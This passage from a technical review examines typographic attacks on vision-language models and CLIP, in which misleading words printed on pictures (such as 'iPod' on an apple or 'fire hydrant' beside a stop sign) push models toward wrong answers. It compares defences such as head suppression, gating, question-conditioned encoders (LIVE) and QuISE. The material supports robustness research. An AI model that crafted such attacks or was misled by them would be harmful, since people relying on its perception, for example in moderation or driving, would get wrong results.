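The results fit this explanation. After training on both kinds of question, four of the six models did better on hard multiple-choice questions with a misleading word than on the same questions without one. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.0% without a word, 97.9% with an easy one and 99.2% with a hard one. A model that ignored the word should score about the same in all three cases. A model that used the word to rule out an option would gain most from a hard one, because it names the wrong option most similar to the right answer, which is the easiest to choose by mistake.

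On the two-option test, a model that rules out the printed word is left with only the right answer. Here, too, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher with misleading words than without them (98.0% compared with 94.5%), as did LLaVA-1.5-7B (91.7% compared with 86.3%).

Ruling out options can't explain all of the improvement, because open-ended questions have none. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on open-ended questions with misleading words rose from 26.0 to 53.9. Its score still fell from 59.3 with easy words to 44.2 with hard ones, but its near-perfect multiple-choice results suggest that the scoring flaw with similar names caused most of that drop.

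Whether a model ignores printed text or has learned to reject it matters outside the test, because labels on real objects are usually right. A model that rejects whatever is printed might not call a labeled jar of salt "salt". Researchers could check for this by printing the correct name on the picture. Accuracy would stay the same if the model ignores text and fall if it rules out the printed word.

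The added text also looks much the same in training and testing. On object questions it always appears in one font and eight bright colours, and on text questions it is white with a black outline. A model could learn to discount text that looks pasted on. SCAM's handwritten notes, which are physically part of the scene, would be a harder test for the trained models.

### Where the model can make the choice

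Waseda and colleagues also trained the vision encoder and the language model separately. The table gives scores with misleading text for object and text questions:

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5-7B, object / text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, object / text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 / 45.1 | 65.9 / 78.1 |
| Vision encoder | 83.8 / 38.4 | 62.3 / 78.1 |
| Language model | 97.8 / 50.0 | 98.5 / 84.7 |
| Both | 97.9 / 53.3 | 98.5 / 85.3 |

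Training the language model alone worked nearly as well as training both parts. Training only the vision encoder made LLaVA better at object questions and worse at text questions, and it hardly changed Qwen.

The encoder can't learn when to weaken text because, in these models, it processes the picture without receiving the question. It therefore produces the same image vectors for "Which object is present?" and "What does the sign say?", and any change that weakens the text in those vectors does so for both questions. The language model receives both the question and the image vectors, so it can use the sign's shape to answer the first question and its letters to answer the second.

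Another solution is to give the question to the encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* does this with an encoder called LIVE. A text encoder turns the instruction into a vector, and a single linear layer converts that vector into extra tokens. The vision transformer processes these tokens along with the image patches, so the instruction can affect how it combines information from the patches.

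To train LIVE, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet pictures, which gave them about 16.4 million examples. They trained the encoder to produce an embedding close to that of the right answer. If s is the similarity between the image embedding and an answer, the loss for that pair is:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−y · (t · s + b))) )

Here y is 1 for the right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the model learns t and b during training. Suppose the training set contained the apple with the "iPod" note. The loss would fall as the embedding moved towards "apple" and away from "iPod" for the question "What fruit is this?", and as it moved towards "iPod" and away from "apple" for "What does the note say?" An encoder that gives the same embedding for both questions can't do well on both, so training pushes the encoder to use the instruction.

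The researchers' attention maps for a labelled apple highlight the label when the instruction is to find the text, and the apple when it is to find the fruit. They also tested reading and object recognition on ImageNet pictures with the name of another class printed on them. LIVE identified 39.0% of the words when asked for the text, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary encoder. It identified 51.5% of the objects when given the prompt "Ignoring text, what is the object?", compared with 48.3% for the ordinary encoder.

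The instruction therefore brought out the text much more than it suppressed it. The wording may be one reason. The researchers warn that text encoders often handle negation poorly, and an instruction to ignore text still contains the word "text". Naming the type of object, as in "What fruit is this?", might work better.

LIVE's accuracy on ordinary pictures also depends heavily on its instructions. One version classified 49.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly with no instruction and 68.2% with "Classify the main object", the best prompt the researchers found. An ordinary CLIP encoder can process a picture once and reuse the embedding for any caption, but LIVE has to process the picture again for each new instruction. The extra processing may not be worthwhile for a generative model, because its language model already receives the question.

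### Three remedies and one stop sign

Defences against misleading text fall into three groups according to when they act. Dyslexify always suppresses the text-reading heads. The gated version from Liu and colleagues suppresses a head only when that head responds unusually strongly, and blurring affects only images in which a detector finds text. LIVE and the models trained on RIO-Bench can decide whether to ignore text based on the question.

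Acting only when text is present sounds like a good compromise, but it solves the wrong problem. This is how each remedy should work with the photograph of a stop sign:

| Situation | Always suppress | Suppress when text is present | Decide by the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fire hydrant" printed on the picture; the question is about the object | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| No added text; the question is what the sign says | Harms reading | Harms reading | Keeps reading |
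| "Go" printed on the picture; the question is what the sign says | Harms reading | Harms reading | Must still choose between two texts |

In the second row, a gate responds to the letters on the sign just as it would to a misleading word. The strength of a head's response can indicate that a picture contains text, but not whether the text is relevant to the question. Gating mainly protects accuracy on pictures without text, where reading doesn't matter. If Liu and colleagues tested their gated models on IIIT5K, where every picture shows a word, the gate would probably be active much of the time and do little to preserve reading. They also chose the gate's threshold to maximize object accuracy on images with misleading words, so the choice did not take reading accuracy into account.

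Lu and colleagues developed QuISE, a defence that uses the question to decide which text in a picture to replace. It edits only the picture, not the model, so it also works on closed models. QuISE first asks the model which text could affect the answer. It then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different words unrelated to the question or the scene, and asks the question again about each. If the two new answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the original.

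Suppose someone has printed "fire hydrant" beside the stop sign, and the question is about the object. QuISE might replace "fire hydrant" with "violin" in one copy and "Tuesday" in the other. If the model answers "stop sign" both times, QuISE uses that as the final answer. When the question is what the sign says and there is no added text, QuISE might replace STOP with the same two words. The model then gives two different answers, so QuISE returns to the original answer, "stop".

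QuISE can't help much with the last row of the table. Both "STOP" and "GO" could affect the answer, so QuISE may replace both. The new answers then probably disagree, and QuISE keeps the original answer even if it was "go".

On three collections of misleading words, QuISE corrected between 67.9% and 75.0% of the errors the words had caused in four models. It spoiled between 0.5% and 1.1% of the answers that were right despite the words. Lu and colleagues also tested QuISE on questions that require reading, which few researchers did for defences from 2026. But those questions use different pictures from the object questions and contain no misleading text, so they don't test selection within one scene as RIO-Bench does. QuISE also needs several extra calls to the model for every question.

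### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Waseda and colleagues' results are strong evidence that generative models don't have to give up reading to resist misleading words. Both Qwen models improved greatly on object questions, while their scores on ordinary text questions changed by no more than 0.3 points. Even if they partly learned to rule out the printed word, they had to read it to do so. The largest LLaVA-1.6 also read well and resisted misleading notes without this kind of training.

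For CLIP, the trade-off is harder to avoid because one embedding has to serve every caption. Materzyńska and colleagues made one projection of that embedding that favoured spelling and another that favoured objects, which suggests it has room for both kinds of information. A user who knew the task in advance could choose between the projections. The large loss of reading comes from removing text information from an embedding that everyone then has to use.

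The IIIT5K results also suggest that interventions could do less harm to reading. ViT-H gained 21 points of protection and lost 12 points in reading, while ViT-L lost 30 points in reading with about the same gain in protection. ViT-L's larger loss may reflect a poor choice of heads. Hufe and colleagues could test this by adding a limit to their search that rejects any head whose removal lowers reading by more than a set amount. If no set of heads then gave much protection, that would be evidence that the same heads are essential for reading and for the written word's influence.

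Reading may also compete somewhat with other tasks, since Steinberg and Gal found that removing text information could improve counting. That competition would make a model slightly worse at other tasks, but it wouldn't prevent the model from using text selectively.

### Where losing text is acceptable

A skin lesion classifier should base its diagnosis on the skin, so it loses little if it can't read. Hufe and colleagues switched off text-reading heads in the model they tested and found no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary images. A permanent change like this also doesn't depend on someone writing a good instruction.

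The same choice could be a mistake elsewhere in medicine. A model that can't read the "R" on an X-ray might identify a finding correctly but place it on the wrong side of the body. The risk is clearer in content moderation, another use of CLIP, where the only offensive part of an image may be an insult printed over a harmless photograph. A system that can't read could let that image through.

A self-driving car has to obey a stop sign but shouldn't brake because someone is wearing a T-shirt with "STOP" on it. No one asks the car a question about each scene, so it can't use a question's wording to decide when to read. It has to judge from the scene whether the word is on a road sign or on something else. RIO-Bench doesn't test this directly, because its misleading words are overlaid on the photograph and aren't part of any object in it.
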